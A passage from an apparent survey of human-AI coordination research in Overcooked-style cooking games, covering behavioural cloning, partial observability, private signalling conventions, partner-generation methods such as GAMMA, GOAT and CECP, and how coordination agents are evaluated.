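A clone that remembers the signal can still misread it if different pairs use it to mean different things. Suppose half the recorded pairs use a step to the left for onions and the other half use it for broccoli. The clone has to guess which ingredient the step means, at least until a delivery in the same game shows which code its partner uses. If all the recordings come from one pair, the clone learns that pair's code and earns 20 points per delivery with the original guide, but loses 20 per delivery with a guide who uses the opposite code.

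Researchers can separate these causes by training clones on different inputs and comparing their loss on the choice of ingredient before testing them in the game. In the idealised example, with pooled recordings and only the first delivery considered, the results would be as follows.

| Input to the clone | Expert saw more | Clone lacks memory | Pairs use different codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current view | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
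| View and history | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| View, history and the pair's identity | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Full state, including the recipe | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Real recordings would give less tidy numbers. The third row also requires several games from each pair, so that some can be used for training and others for the comparison. With data from a single pair, detecting a private code would instead require a test with other partners.

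### What OvercookedV2 hides

Limiting what each cook can see isn't enough to make information matter. The original kitchen involves no chance, and every game starts from the same positions. A team could learn one fixed sequence of moves and repeat it without looking at anything. Gessler and colleagues therefore combined a limited view with unpredictable recipes and starting positions:

- Each cook sees only the cells within a set distance. In the main experiments this was two cells in every direction, which makes a 5 × 5 square.
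- A recipe indicator shows the soup to make, and only a cook close enough to see it can read it. The recipe changes at random after each delivery.
- The cooks start in random places, facing random directions.
- Some layouts have a button that displays the recipe for a limited time, but each press costs points.

A wrong delivery loses 20 points. Without this penalty, a cook who can reach everything could ignore the partner, alternate between two recipes and still average 10 points per delivery. The penalty lowers that average to zero.

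The game includes the five original kitchens and three new classes of layout, each with a simple and a more complex version. In Grounded Coordination, one cook sees the recipe and the other makes the soup. The informed cook can invent a signal that carries no penalty, such as leaving an item on a counter, or press a button that does carry one. The button is the safer choice with a stranger, because its display means the same thing to everyone.

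Test-Time Protocol Formation has no such button, but the cooks get feedback when a delivery is correct. Two strangers can use this feedback to work out a code. If the informed cook puts an onion on the counter and the partner's onion soup succeeds, both learn something about what the onion means. They have to work out the code during the game because no code fixed in advance would suit every partner.

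Demo Cook has no button and no feedback, so the informed cook has to show the recipe by starting it. The partner has to infer from an onion in the pot that the recipe is onion soup.

### Good teams that fail with strangers

Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents with each of four methods. The first was plain self-play. The second, state augmentation, starts practice games from a wide range of situations. The other two are meant to prepare agents for unfamiliar partners. Other-play, which Hu and colleagues proposed to prevent arbitrary conventions, randomly swaps the two ingredients in what each agent sees during training. Fictitious co-play, from Strouse and colleagues, trains an agent with self-play agents saved at different stages of their training.

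The table gives self-play agents' score with their own partners, then each method's cross-play score. The self-play score for Demo Cook Wide is the sum of the cross-play score and the published gap.

| Layout | Self-play, own partner | Self-play, cross-play | State augmentation, cross-play | Other-play, cross-play | Fictitious co-play, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination Simple | 154 | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
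| Grounded Coordination Ring | 164 | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 |
| Test-Time Simple | 145 | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Test-Time Wide | 194 | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 |
| Demo Cook Simple | 172 | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |
| Demo Cook Wide | about 180 | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 |

A team that stands still all game scores zero, so self-play agents paired with strangers did worse than standing still in four of the six layouts. A score of −55 means nearly three more wrong soups than right ones. The standard deviation there was 124 points, so some pairs did much better than others. One would expect that spread if some agents happened to share a code and others had opposite ones, though the average alone can't prove it.

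Recordings of the games support this reading. Gessler and colleagues saw self-play agents signal by placing an ingredient on the middle counter. When paired with unfamiliar partners, the same agents stopped working or kept delivering the wrong soup.

The other methods had a smaller drop in score with strangers, partly because they scored lower with familiar partners. In Grounded Coordination Simple, other-play scored 122 with its own partner and 4 with strangers, and fictitious co-play scored 64 and 46. Swapping the ingredients doesn't rule out every private code. In principle, two agents could still agree that an onion on the counter means "not onion", because that rule works just as well after a swap.

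State augmentation did best in Demo Cook Simple, where it raised the cross-play score from 36 to 112. The original score was probably low partly because players met unfamiliar situations, rather than because they misread signals, since starting a soup has an obvious meaning.

Gessler and colleagues expected another method, off-belief learning, to do well in Grounded Coordination by using the button, but they did not test it. None of the four methods they tested comes close to solving the Test-Time layouts.

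All these agents learned from rewards rather than demonstrations. But someone who wanted unlimited demonstrations for these layouts would probably record self-play teams, and the recordings would contain many private signals. A perfect clone of one cook from such a team would average about 154 points in Grounded Coordination Simple with its original partner and about −55 with a partner from another team.

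### Does memory help?

Gessler and colleagues gave their agents a recurrent layer because they thought the agents needed it to remember the recipe. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, tested whether such memory helps in 37 scenarios from several popular test games. The scenarios included the five original kitchens and eleven OvercookedV2 layouts, six new and five versions of the originals.

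For each scenario, they trained matched agents with and without a recurrent layer, ten runs of each. They counted memory as useful if the agents with memory scored significantly higher and their actions also depended on the past. Their other measures look at how well one thing predicts another:

- Use of history is how much an agent's past helps to predict its action when its current view is already known.
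- Private information is how much one agent's view and past help to predict its teammate's action, beyond what the teammate's own view and past reveal.
- Synchronous coordination is how closely two agents' actions at the same step go together, beyond what their current views explain.
- Temporal coordination is how much one agent's past helps to predict the other's next action, beyond the other's own past.

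To judge whether a value was more than noise, Tessera and colleagues shuffled each agent's actions within an episode and recalculated the measure. A scenario passed if the real value was higher than the shuffled one for at least one agent under at least one training method.

| Finding | Original layouts | OvercookedV2 layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Memory raises the score | 0 of 5 | 0 of 11 |
| Teammate's private information matters | 1 of 5 (20%) | 9 of 11 (82%) |
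| Synchronous coordination | 5 of 5 | 9 of 11 |
| Temporal coordination | 2 of 5 | 11 of 11 |

The zero for the original kitchens is expected, since agents can see everything relevant, but the zero for OvercookedV2 is surprising. Agents with memory had a lower median score than matched agents without it in nine of the eleven layouts, by as much as 61 points in Demo Cook Simple.

The rise from 20% to 82% fits the design of OvercookedV2, and Tessera and colleagues treat it as support for their measure. But the definition has a problem, because each agent chooses its action using only its own view and memory. If a calculation accounted for both exactly, the teammate's information could not improve the prediction of that action, and the measure's true value would be zero.

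The positive values must therefore come from accounting for them imperfectly. The estimates for agents without memory show how large that error can be. In the original kitchens, the past appears to explain 10% to 17% of the remaining uncertainty about these agents' actions, although they can't use the past. The highest private-information estimates in the six new layouts are 10% to 12%, and they may mainly show that the two cooks' views differ, which is true by design. Comparing scores with and without memory avoids this weakness.

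### Why memory might not pay

Tessera and colleagues don't establish why memory failed to help in OvercookedV2, so the explanations here are inferences.

Objects in the kitchen may serve as memory. The new layouts have two recipes, each made from three of the same ingredient, so a single onion on a counter can show the whole recipe for as long as it stays there. A half-filled pot or an item in a cook's hands can do the same. The self-play agents that put ingredients on the middle counter had found a signal that lasts. One could test this explanation by clearing the counters every few steps and repeating the comparison. If memory then raised the score, objects on the counters had probably been replacing it.

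Recurrent agents may also be harder to train. In the original Asymmetric Advantages, the median difference was 220 points in favour of agents without memory. Nothing is hidden from players in that layout, and a recurrent agent could match the others by ignoring its memory, so such a large deficit suggests a training problem. The same problem could hide a real benefit of memory in OvercookedV2. However, memory helped in all 15 scenarios from two other sets of games, one with moving dots and one modelled on StarCraft combat, so the comparison can detect a benefit in at least some games.

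A third possibility is that memory matters mostly when agents are paired with strangers. Agents that trained together already share a code, and they can choose one that needs no memory. Two strangers in a Test-Time layout can use the feedback only if they remember which signal came before a successful delivery. Tessera and colleagues measured scores only for teams that had trained together.

The result doesn't mean that clones can do without memory, because Tessera and colleagues studied agents trained on rewards, which can develop signals that suit a partner without memory. A clone has to work with the expert's habits. A person may glance at the recipe, remember it and leave no reminder on the counter, so a memoryless clone of that person would have to guess the recipe. A clone doesn't need memory if the expert is an agent without it.

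Niemantsverdriet found that adding past actions made clones worse, but those clones played in kitchens where nothing was hidden, so the result may not hold when players see only part of the kitchen. A better test for a new dataset is to compare clones with and without memory at the steps where the recipe determines the choice.

### Predicting a partner who is out of sight

A limited view can hide the partner as well as the recipe. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, studied kitchens where the partner keeps moving out of view. Their method, PIP, first builds a generator of varied training partners, then trains an agent to work with them while guessing what it can't see.

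The generator learns from recorded games between 24 trained agents. An encoder compresses a player's behaviour in a recording into 16 numbers, *z*, and a decoder learns to predict the player's next action from *z* and what that player has seen so far. The decoder is essentially a behavioural clone whose style depends on *z*, so new values of *z* produce new partners. But if the encoder receives only what one player saw, it can fail to distinguish players who behave differently, and the generated partners become less varied.

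Yang and colleagues therefore train two encoders. The "teacher" receives everything that either player saw, and the "student" receives one player's view. The student's loss is

*L* = *L*_student + λ KL(*q*_teacher(*z*) ‖ *q*_student(*z*))

*L*_student is the student's ordinary training loss, and the second term penalises the student for describing a recording differently from the teacher, with λ = 10. This deliberate information gap between teacher and learner does less harm than the gap in the soup example because the generator never has to work out the hidden information during a game. It gets its style from *z* and chooses its actions from its own limited view.

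In the second stage, an agent learns to cook with the generated partners through reinforcement learning. A separate recurrent network estimates the partner's current position, its positions up to 20 steps ahead, and its likely actions. The simulator supplies the correct answers for training these estimates, but the agent never receives them as input. During a game, it acts on its own view and the estimates. Recordings of cooks usually include both players' positions, so one could train a clone with the same extra prediction task, but Yang and colleagues didn't try this.

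PIP scored 402.3 points in Counter Circuit with a 5 × 5 view and 12 unfamiliar partners trained to have particular preferences. GAMMA, the method from *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, scored 349.6, and GOAT, which searches the generator for difficult partners, scored 325.9. PIP's lead is clear because the standard errors are below 6 points.

The scores are oddly high compared with the 163 that Gessler and colleagues' self-play agents averaged in the fully visible version of Counter Circuit, even though both studies list 400-step episodes or use the usual rules. The scoring or the rules probably differ, so the numbers are useful only for comparing methods within the study.

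The main tests used Burrito, another cooking game, with a 7 × 7 view.

| Burrito layout | PIP | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 249.0 | 165.5 |
| Hallway | 78.1 | 61.5 |
| Forced Coordination | 25.4 | 24.0 |
| Ring | 125.8 | 77.3 |

PIP's standard error in Forced Coordination is 8.9 points, so there is no evidence of a benefit in that layout. In the Open layout, Yang and colleagues also tested the parts separately. The baseline scored 163.3. Adding only the two-encoder generator raised the score to 181.6, and adding only the guesses about the partner raised it to 183.1. Adding both raised it to 249.0, a gain more than twice the sum of the separate gains. This is probably because learning to predict partners is more useful when the training partners are varied.

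The researchers tested whether the agent was using its guesses by blocking those guesses from reaching the part of the network that chooses actions. The score fell most with the partners who spent the most time out of view. In a study with 66 people, also in Burrito, participants scored highest with PIP and ranked it first more often than GAMMA or GOAT.

PIP addresses only the problem of a hidden partner. Yang and colleagues didn't test it with a hidden recipe in Overcooked, so it may still misinterpret a private signal.

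### Sharing attention

People often coordinate by noticing what the other person is looking at. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) give artificial agents a similar signal. Their method, MATE, shares the agents' attention maps, which show how much weight an agent's network gives to each part of its view.

At every step, each agent receives its partner's map from the previous step. During training, an object detector adds up how much of agent *i*'s attention falls on each object *e*, giving a share *p*ᵢ(*e*). MATE then adds a loss for each agent that is low when its attention is on the objects its partner *j* will focus on soon:

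*L*ᵢ = −Σₑ *q*ⱼ(*e*) log *p*ᵢ(*e*)

The weight *q*ⱼ(*e*) is higher for objects the partner will attend to sooner. MATE also uses other-play, so agents can't rely on habits such as "always choose the red one."

A small card game shows why sharing attention can help. Two agents have seven steps to settle on one of five cards, then choose privately and score 1 if they match. With other-play alone, they can't agree on a favourite colour or position in advance and have no way to agree during the game, so they match only by chance. MATE agents from separate training runs matched 82% of the time. When Benintendi and colleagues removed other-play, the shared maps or the extra loss, cross-play scores fell to chance.

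In OvercookedV2, they tested one layout, Demo Cook Simple.

| Method | Own partner | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 167.6 | 104.2 ± 17.8 |
| Other-play | not compared here | 116.8 ± 10.9 |
| High-entropy training | not compared here | 125.3 ± 14.4 |
| MATE | 143.3 | 132.2 ± 3.0 |

High-entropy training is ordinary self-play with a strong reward for varied actions. The margins are standard errors, so MATE's lead over high-entropy training could be due to chance. But MATE's cross-play results vary much less, and its scores with familiar and unfamiliar partners are close.

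How the agents see the kitchen may matter more than the new method. Gessler and colleagues reported a cross-play score of 47 for other-play in this layout, 70 points lower than Benintendi and colleagues did. Benintendi and colleagues attribute the improvement to centring each agent's view on the agent itself. In the earlier format, the visible cells kept their places on a map of the whole kitchen, and agents formed habits tied to particular locations. MATE added about a further 15 points. A centred view is therefore worth trying before anything more elaborate when cloning cooks with a limited view.

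MATE also had limited opportunity to help. The agents share attention maps only for the part of the kitchen the receiver can see, so that the maps don't reveal the recipe, and the cooks' views overlapped in only 262 of 400 steps.

Benintendi and colleagues tested only artificial partners. A human partner has no attention map to share, so a version for people would probably need an eye tracker or some other way to estimate where they are looking. The existing recordings of human play store positions and actions but not gaze, so a clone trained on them would have no human attention to copy.

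## Training an agent to play with cloned people

Even an incomplete clone of a person can be a useful practice partner. Researchers can train a different agent to cook well alongside the clone, instead of relying on the clone itself to cook well. That agent is trained with reinforcement learning, so the skill of the people in the recordings doesn't limit it.

### Making the clone part of the kitchen

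The procedure starts by freezing the clone, so that its weights no longer change. The learner then plays a one-player game in which the clone's moves are part of how the kitchen behaves. If the learner takes action *a* and the clone takes action *b*, the probability that state *s*′ follows state *s* is

*T*_clone(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) = Σ_b π_clone(*b* | *s*) *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*, *b*)

With the clone frozen, any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can search for the best response to it, which is the policy π with the highest return *J*(π, π_clone). The clone stays frozen because two policies that learn together, as in self-play, can settle on a convention that only they use.

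Training an agent with the clone from the start works badly in most kitchens. Carroll and colleagues found that agents trained this way often never learned to cook and let a competent clone earn all the points. An untrained agent mostly gets in the way, so it probably raises the score sooner by standing aside than by trying to help.

They therefore started with pure self-play and gradually shifted to training with the clone. In Cramped Room, the share of self-play stayed at 100% for the first 500,000 steps, fell linearly to zero at 3 million, and stayed there. In Asymmetric Advantages, the shift ran from 1 million to 7 million steps. Forced Coordination needed no self-play phase, because an agent there gets no reward if it does nothing.

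### The 2019 comparison

Carroll and colleagues compared six kinds of agent:

- **Self-play.**
- **Population-based training:** three agents that train in every pairing. After each round, a copy of the best agent, with slightly altered training settings, replaces the worst.
- **Coupled planning:** a search program that works out a near-optimal plan for both cooks, takes the first step, sees what the partner did and plans again.
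- **Planning with the clone:** a search program that plans only its own moves and uses the clone to predict the partner's.
- **The clone itself.**
- **The clone-trained agent:** the approximate best response described above.

The test partner was the human proxy, a clone trained on the other half of the recordings. The learning agents played 100 games of 400 steps for each of five training runs. The point of comparison was the "gold standard" agent, which had trained with the proxy itself.

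The self-play and population agents scored very well when paired with agents like themselves but far worse with the proxy. The clone-trained agent did much better with the proxy and came closer to the gold standard. The clone itself usually scored between the self-play and population agents and the clone-trained agent. Imitation alone therefore worked better with the proxy than self-play did, and adding reinforcement learning improved on it.

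Self-play agents would lose points with a partner as slow and clumsy as the proxy even if they handled it perfectly. But the gold-standard agent scored much more with the same partner, so the proxy's weakness can't explain the self-play agents' whole drop in score.

Planning was practical in only two layouts. The coupled planner beat the learned agents when paired with itself but scored far below the gold standard when paired with the proxy, largely because its plans assumed a partner moving at full speed. A planner with an exact model of the proxy performed well. A planner that used the clone to predict the proxy's moves often got stuck in the loops described earlier and scored little or nothing. Because it never varied its moves, even small errors in its model of the partner could cause this failure.

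### Sixty people

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people on Mechanical Turk. Each person played all five layouts with one kind of agent: self-play, population or clone-trained. The clone-trained agent scored highest in three layouts and about the same as the better of the other agents in the remaining two. Agent type had a significant effect on scores in an analysis of variance, *F*(2, 224) = 6.49, *p* < .01. The clone-trained agent scored significantly higher than both the self-play agent (*p* = .01) and the population agent (*p* < .01). In some cases, it also scored significantly more with a person than two people scored together.

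The result is less secure than those figures suggest. The researchers removed 41 games, including many in which people, perhaps testing the agent's limits, mostly watched it or got in its way. When the uncooperative games were included, the lead over self-play just missed significance (*p* = .06). The overall effect in that analysis was reported as *F*(2, 250) = 4.10, *p* < .01, but that *F* corresponds to a *p* of about .018.

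The analysis must also have counted each game as a separate observation, since 60 people can't give 224 degrees of freedom. One person's games tend to resemble each other, so five of them are weaker evidence than five games by different people. The clone-trained agent was probably the better partner for people, but its advantage was smaller than with the proxy.

Carroll and colleagues suspect that people narrowed the gap by learning to work around the self-play agents. People had to adapt less to the clone-trained agent. In Asymmetric Advantages, self-play agents used only the top pot and waited there while the human filled the bottom one, whereas the clone-trained agent used both. In Coordination Ring, the clone-trained agent kept to the shorter path when carrying a dish to a finished soup, but usually went in the direction the human chose when carrying onions.

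Carroll and colleagues raise another possible explanation for the agent's success. A clone acts more randomly than a self-play agent, so it may simply lead its partner into more varied situations, and its resemblance to people may not matter. They reply that population training should also make an agent more robust, yet a population-trained agent had the same trouble as a self-play agent. They add that the coupled planner did badly with the proxy even though a planner can handle any state.

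The first reply is weak because a population of three similar networks isn't very varied. The planner is better evidence that wrong expectations about a partner lower the score. But it doesn't show that the learning agent benefited from the clone's human habits, and Carroll and colleagues concede that training on a wide enough set of states might recover most of the loss.

### How a poor clone misleads its partner

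The clone-trained agent had no clear lead in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. The clones in these layouts were poor models of human play, so the agent had learned to expect partners that didn't behave like real people.

Suppose that passing onions across the counter would earn 160 points with a person, while carrying them around it would earn 100. If the clone ignores onions on the counter, passing earns almost nothing in training, so the agent learns to carry them and scores 60 points fewer than it could with every real partner. Something similar may have happened in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, where one participant complained that a clone-trained agent "didn't see the onions on the counter that I had placed".

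The opposite error is also harmful. If the clone always backs out of a corridor, the agent learns to enter without waiting and collides with people who don't give way.

A short calculation shows how good the clone has to be. Write *c* for the clone and *h* for the person, and let π_c and π_h be the best responses to each. Suppose that, for every policy the agent could adopt, its score with the clone is within Δ points of its score with the person. Then

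*J*(π_c, *h*) ≥ *J*(π_c, *c*) − Δ ≥ *J*(π_h, *c*) − Δ ≥ *J*(π_h, *h*) − 2Δ

The middle step holds because π_c is the best policy for playing with the clone. If Δ is 20 points, training with the clone instead of the person lowers the agent's score by at most 40 points.

It is difficult to make a clone respond as a person would to every policy the agent might try. The recordings contain people playing with people, so they provide little evidence of how a person would respond to an agent that does something unusual. Reinforcement learning tries many unusual behaviors and keeps whatever earns points, so it can find and exploit the clone's mistakes in the situations where the clone has the least data.

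### Starting the clone from good play

One way to improve the clone is to start its training from expert play. *Optimal Behavior Prior* (Yang, Carroll and Dragan, 2022) argues that people play more like an expert than like a random agent. A new network begins with nearly random choices, so it has to use scarce human data to learn basics such as putting onions in pots.

The method first trains one self-play agent on small kitchens drawn from about 10¹³ possible layouts. It then copies that agent's weights into the human model and continues training by ordinary cloning. The network now only has to learn from the recordings how people differ from good play, such as how often they pause. A variant freezes every layer except the last, which limits how far the model can move from its starting point.

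The training data came from 20 games in 20 different kitchens, and the researchers tested the models in five other kitchens. They gave the models the full description of the state, 910 numbers, instead of the hand-made features from 2019. The plain clone scored zero in all five test kitchens when paired with itself. The clones that started from good play made deliveries, and their scores came much closer to those of the player they imitated.

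The two kinds of clone had almost the same cross-entropy loss. The plain clone kept its loss low mainly by predicting "wait", which was usually correct because the imitated player stood still on about 55% of steps.

Agents trained with the better clones had the highest scores in almost all the test kitchens, sometimes by small margins. Agents trained with the plain clone did worse than the self-play agent, so training with a bad model of people can be worse than assuming that people play perfectly.

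No people took part in these experiments. Yang, Carroll and Dragan call the work a "simulated user study" because a program with settings partly fitted to human data supplied both the demonstrations and the test partner. They report that real players' main weakness in such kitchens is slowness and that their strategies differ little from those of self-play agents. If the program is mostly a slow version of a good player, an agent that already plays well is an ideal starting point for copying it. People with more unusual habits might be harder to copy from that starting point.

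### Generating many partners

Even a better clone gives the agent only one partner to train with, whereas people play in different ways. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* found that human players divided the work in ways that clones never did. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* presents GAMMA, which replaces the single clone with a model that can produce many partners.

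Its generator works like the one in PIP, with an encoder that sums up a player's style in 16 numbers, *z*, and a decoder that acts in that style. Training maximises

E[ Σₜ log *p*(*a*ₜ | *z*, τₜ) ] − β KL( *q*(*z* | τ) ‖ *N*(0, *I*) )

where τₜ is the game up to step *t* and τ is the whole recording. The first term is the familiar cloning objective. The second keeps the styles close to a standard bell curve, so that a random draw from that curve should decode into a believable partner. In each practice game, the agent meets a partner with a newly drawn *z* and learns by reinforcement to score with it.

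The generator can learn from people or from artificial agents. The researchers used human recordings and three artificial populations, each with a different way of encouraging variety:

- Fictitious co-play saves self-play agents early, midway and late in training, so they differ in skill.
- MEP (maximum entropy population) rewards the population for varied actions.
- CoMeDi trains partners that score badly with one another, with a safeguard against deliberate sabotage.

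Eighty people recruited through Prolific, another site for paid online tasks, played 60-second games with nine agents. They played in two kitchens, Counter Circuit and a harder version called Multi-strategy Counter, where cooks can make onion or tomato soup and a wrong ingredient can ruin the dish. The table shows the mean scores of agents trained directly with each source of partners and agents trained with a generator that had learned from the same source. For human recordings, "direct" means training with a plain clone.

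| Source | Counter Circuit, direct | Counter Circuit, generator | Multi-strategy, direct | Multi-strategy, generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play | 26 | 58 | 34 | 65 |
| CoMeDi | 57 | 72 | 27 | 35 |
| MEP | 76 | 81 | 64 | 88 |
| Human recordings | 54 | 60 | 85 | 78 |

The generator raised the mean in seven of the eight comparisons, although the gain for MEP in Counter Circuit could easily be due to chance (*p* = .64). It didn't help in the harder kitchen when it learned only from human recordings, perhaps because there were too few of them for a flexible model to learn from.

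A generator also can't produce strategies that are missing from the population it learns from. In Multi-strategy Counter, an onion cook and a tomato cook can permanently ruin a pot, so CoMeDi's population-building method avoided including both types. None of the partners in its population used tomatoes, and neither did any that the generator produced.

The strongest agent used both kinds of data. The researchers first trained its generator on the MEP population, then fine-tuned the decoder on the human recordings. They also encoded those recordings, took the average style *z̄*, and drew the training partners from a bell curve centred on *z̄*. This human-adapted agent scored 91 in Counter Circuit and 93 in Multi-strategy Counter.

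The paper's text reports that its method beats the most competitive earlier methods by 60% and 43%, but in the published scores, the lead is 20% over MEP in the first kitchen and 9% over the plain clone-trained agent in the second. The 9% lead isn't statistically significant (*p* = .43).

### Searching for difficult partners

GAMMA draws its partners at random, so the agent spends much of its practice with partners it already handles well. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents GOAT, which adds an adversary that searches for partners the agent handles poorly. GOAT is one of the competing methods in the study of partners who move out of view.

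An adversary that simply minimised the team's score would choose useless partners. When the researchers tried this, it settled on one small region of styles, including a partner that stood still in a corner. GOAT instead rewards the adversary for regret:

Regret = *J*(partner, partner) − *J*(partner, agent)

A partner that does nothing scores zero with a copy of itself, so its regret can't be positive. A partner that scores 200 points with a copy of itself and 60 with the agent has a regret of 140. That partner can cook, and the agent can learn from it.

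The adversary can choose only *z*. The generator's weights stay frozen, so the adversary can't train a partner to sabotage the game. The researchers saw the adversary concentrate on one group of styles and later move to another, presumably once the agent had learned to cope with the first.

In a study with 40 people, GOAT scored 38% higher than the previous best method in Multi-strategy Counter. In Counter Circuit, it was not significantly better than GAMMA (*p* = .35) or plain MEP. Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that all three are near the best possible score there. In the earlier study, however, the human-adapted version of GAMMA outscored the version used here by ten points in the same kitchen, which casts some doubt on this explanation.

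The smallest *p*-value in the GOAT study is about 10⁻¹⁸⁰. A *t*-test on one score from each of the 40 participants could hardly produce a value that small, so the analysis must have counted far more observations than participants. The 38% lead is large enough to take seriously, but the published tests understate the uncertainty.

### Changing the kitchen as well

All the agents in the GAMMA and GOAT studies trained for one kitchen at a time. Zhang and colleagues later varied the partners and the kitchens together. In their method, CECP (Cross-Environment Co-Play), several agents first learn by self-play, each across a stream of randomly generated kitchens. The final agent then practises with six of them, saved at early, middle and late stages of training, in an equally varied set of kitchens.

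The final agent also has to predict the next state of the game from what it has seen so far and its own next action. It can't do this well without anticipating its partner's move. Without this extra task, its scores with unfamiliar agents were clearly lower.

A simple foraging game shows why both kinds of variety matter. Two agents score when they meet at either of two goals. Agents trained with fixed goal locations failed when the goals moved. Agents trained by self-play with varied locations coped with new locations but did less well with new partners. They scored about half as much as CECP when both the locations and the partners were new.

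Each of 73 people played in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit, with six agents in random order. CECP scored significantly higher than the other five, which included fictitious co-play, MEP and CoMeDi. This is impressive because CECP had never trained in either kitchen, whereas those three had trained specifically for the kitchen they were tested in. People also rated CECP as more adaptive and less frustrating.

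The varied kitchens and the prediction task are more likely causes of the gain than unusually varied partners. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the members of each population differed in their choice of action in the five original kitchens. CECP's population differed least, averaging 0.30, against 0.31 for fictitious co-play, 0.34 for MEP and 0.43 for CoMeDi.

The agent seems to respond to its partner's skill. In one situation in Coordination Ring, it holds an onion while one pot contains two onions and a nearer pot contains one. With a well-trained partner, it tends to use the nearer pot, apparently because the partner is likely to fill the other. With a beginner, it tends to complete the pot that needs one more onion, so that at least one soup starts cooking.

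### What human recordings add

CECP and GOAT succeed without training on human data, so the recordings may not be worth collecting. Direct comparisons between clone-trained agents and fictitious co-play have produced conflicting results. Strouse and colleagues found in 2021 that fictitious co-play scored significantly higher with new human partners than an agent trained with a clone. In the GAMMA study, the clone-trained agent scored about twice as much as fictitious co-play in both kitchens.

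Artificial populations vary too much for one result to show whether cloned people are better training partners. In Counter Circuit, agents trained with artificial populations scored from 26 (fictitious co-play) to 76 (MEP), and the clone-trained agent scored 54. In Multi-strategy Counter, the clone-trained agent outscored the agents trained with each of the three artificial populations. Human recordings may be more useful there because they show people choosing between soups, which an artificial population might never learn to do.

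The fairest comparison is between the two GAMMA agents whose generators both learned from MEP, one with human adaptation and one without:

| Kitchen | Without human data | With human data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 81.1 ± 2.0 | 91.1 ± 3.0 | 10.0 |
| Multi-strategy Counter | 88.3 ± 2.5 | 93.1 ± 3.2 | 4.8 |

The margins are standard errors. The first difference is 2.8 times its standard error and the second is 1.2 times, so there is fair evidence of a benefit in the first kitchen and little in the second.

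Using human data can also hurt performance. In an earlier round of the study, adjusting the whole generator to the recordings, instead of only the decoder, gave 92 points in Counter Circuit but 34 in Multi-strategy Counter. The researchers attribute the low score to overfitting, since they had fewer recordings for Multi-strategy Counter. In later simulations, a stronger penalty on the generator's styles largely fixed the problem.

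The value of human data is hard to judge from newer studies because they leave out relevant competing agents. GOAT clearly beat a clone-trained agent in both kitchens, but its study with people didn't include the human-adapted version of GAMMA. CECP's study didn't include a clone-trained agent.

*Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026) also reports no human tests of an agent trained on a plain clone. Its new agent trained with 16 artificial partners and learned to switch between a few distinct skills as its partner's behaviour changed. With 24 people, it outscored an earlier skill-switching agent in all five original kitchens, for instance by 118 to 80 in Cramped Room, but no other agents were tested with people. In *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026), 30 people played with MEP, GAMMA and a new agent, but not with an agent trained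 on a plain clone.

On present evidence, developers who already have recordings of human play should use them to adapt a varied set of artificial partners, because training an agent with only a single clone is risky. Developers can still train a good partner for people without recordings. Measuring what the recordings contribute would require training GOAT or CECP with and without them and testing both versions with the same people.

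## Choosing test partners and reporting scores

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so researchers usually run cheaper tests first. Shih and colleagues divide evaluation into three kinds. In offline evaluation, the agent predicts an expert's next action from recordings, without playing the game. In static evaluation, the agent plays with a partner that follows a fixed policy, responding to what happens in the kitchen but never learning. In online evaluation, the partner can learn during the test, as people do.

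The table lists the common tests from cheapest to most expensive.

| Test | Kind | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting held-out expert actions | Offline | The agent chooses like the expert in situations the expert reached | Whether it can recover from its own mistakes |
| Playing with the training partner | Static | The pair has learned to cook | Whether either agent can work with anyone else |
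| Cross-play | Static | Separate training runs produce compatible agents | Whether people play in a compatible way |
| Playing with a human proxy | Static | The agent copes with a rough model of a person | Whether it copes with people, who adapt |
| Playing with people | Online | The agent works with people like the participants | Why it works, and whether it suits other people |

### Predicting the expert's next move

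The offline score is the average cross-entropy loss on recordings the agent hasn't trained on. Shih and colleagues wanted agents that adapt, so each agent first learned from about 1,000 steps of an unfamiliar partner's moves and then predicted the expert's moves in the same game. This test takes little computing and doesn't require a working copy of the game.

The loss counts every step equally, although a few steps decide the score. Yang, Carroll and Dragan's two kinds of clone had almost the same loss, yet one never served a soup when paired with itself. The loss also penalises good moves the expert happened not to make. If the expert goes clockwise in Coordination Ring and the agent gives that direction a probability of 10%, the loss for that step is 2.3, even if the other direction would work just as well.

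The handling of very small probabilities can also affect the result. When Carroll and colleagues compared how well agents predicted human moves, they raised any probability below 0.001 to 0.001 to avoid numerical errors. This caps the loss at 6.9 per step. Suppose an agent gives the human's move a probability of 90% at 95 steps out of 100 and one in a million at the other five. Its average loss is 0.79 without the cap and 0.45 with it. The cap mainly helped the self-play and population agents, which most often gave the human's move a very low probability, but they still predicted human moves worse than the clones did.

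In Overcooked, Shih and colleagues' offline results followed much the same pattern as their static results. This only mildly supports offline testing, because three of the five methods had nearly identical static scores.

### Familiar partners and strangers

An agent that scores badly with its own training partner probably hasn't learned the task, so testing it with new partners is of little use. But its score with its training partner isn't always an upper limit on its scores with others. In one starting position in Asymmetric Advantages, Carroll and colleagues found that an agent paired with the human proxy outscored a pair of agents trained by self-play. They suspect that the role the proxy played there is hard to learn through reinforcement learning.

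Cross-play replaces the partner an agent trained with by one from another training run. Suppose agents A, B and C trained separately. Each score below is an average over both starting positions.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 200 | 20 | 180 |
| **B** | 20 | 200 | 40 |
| **C** | 180 | 40 | 200 |

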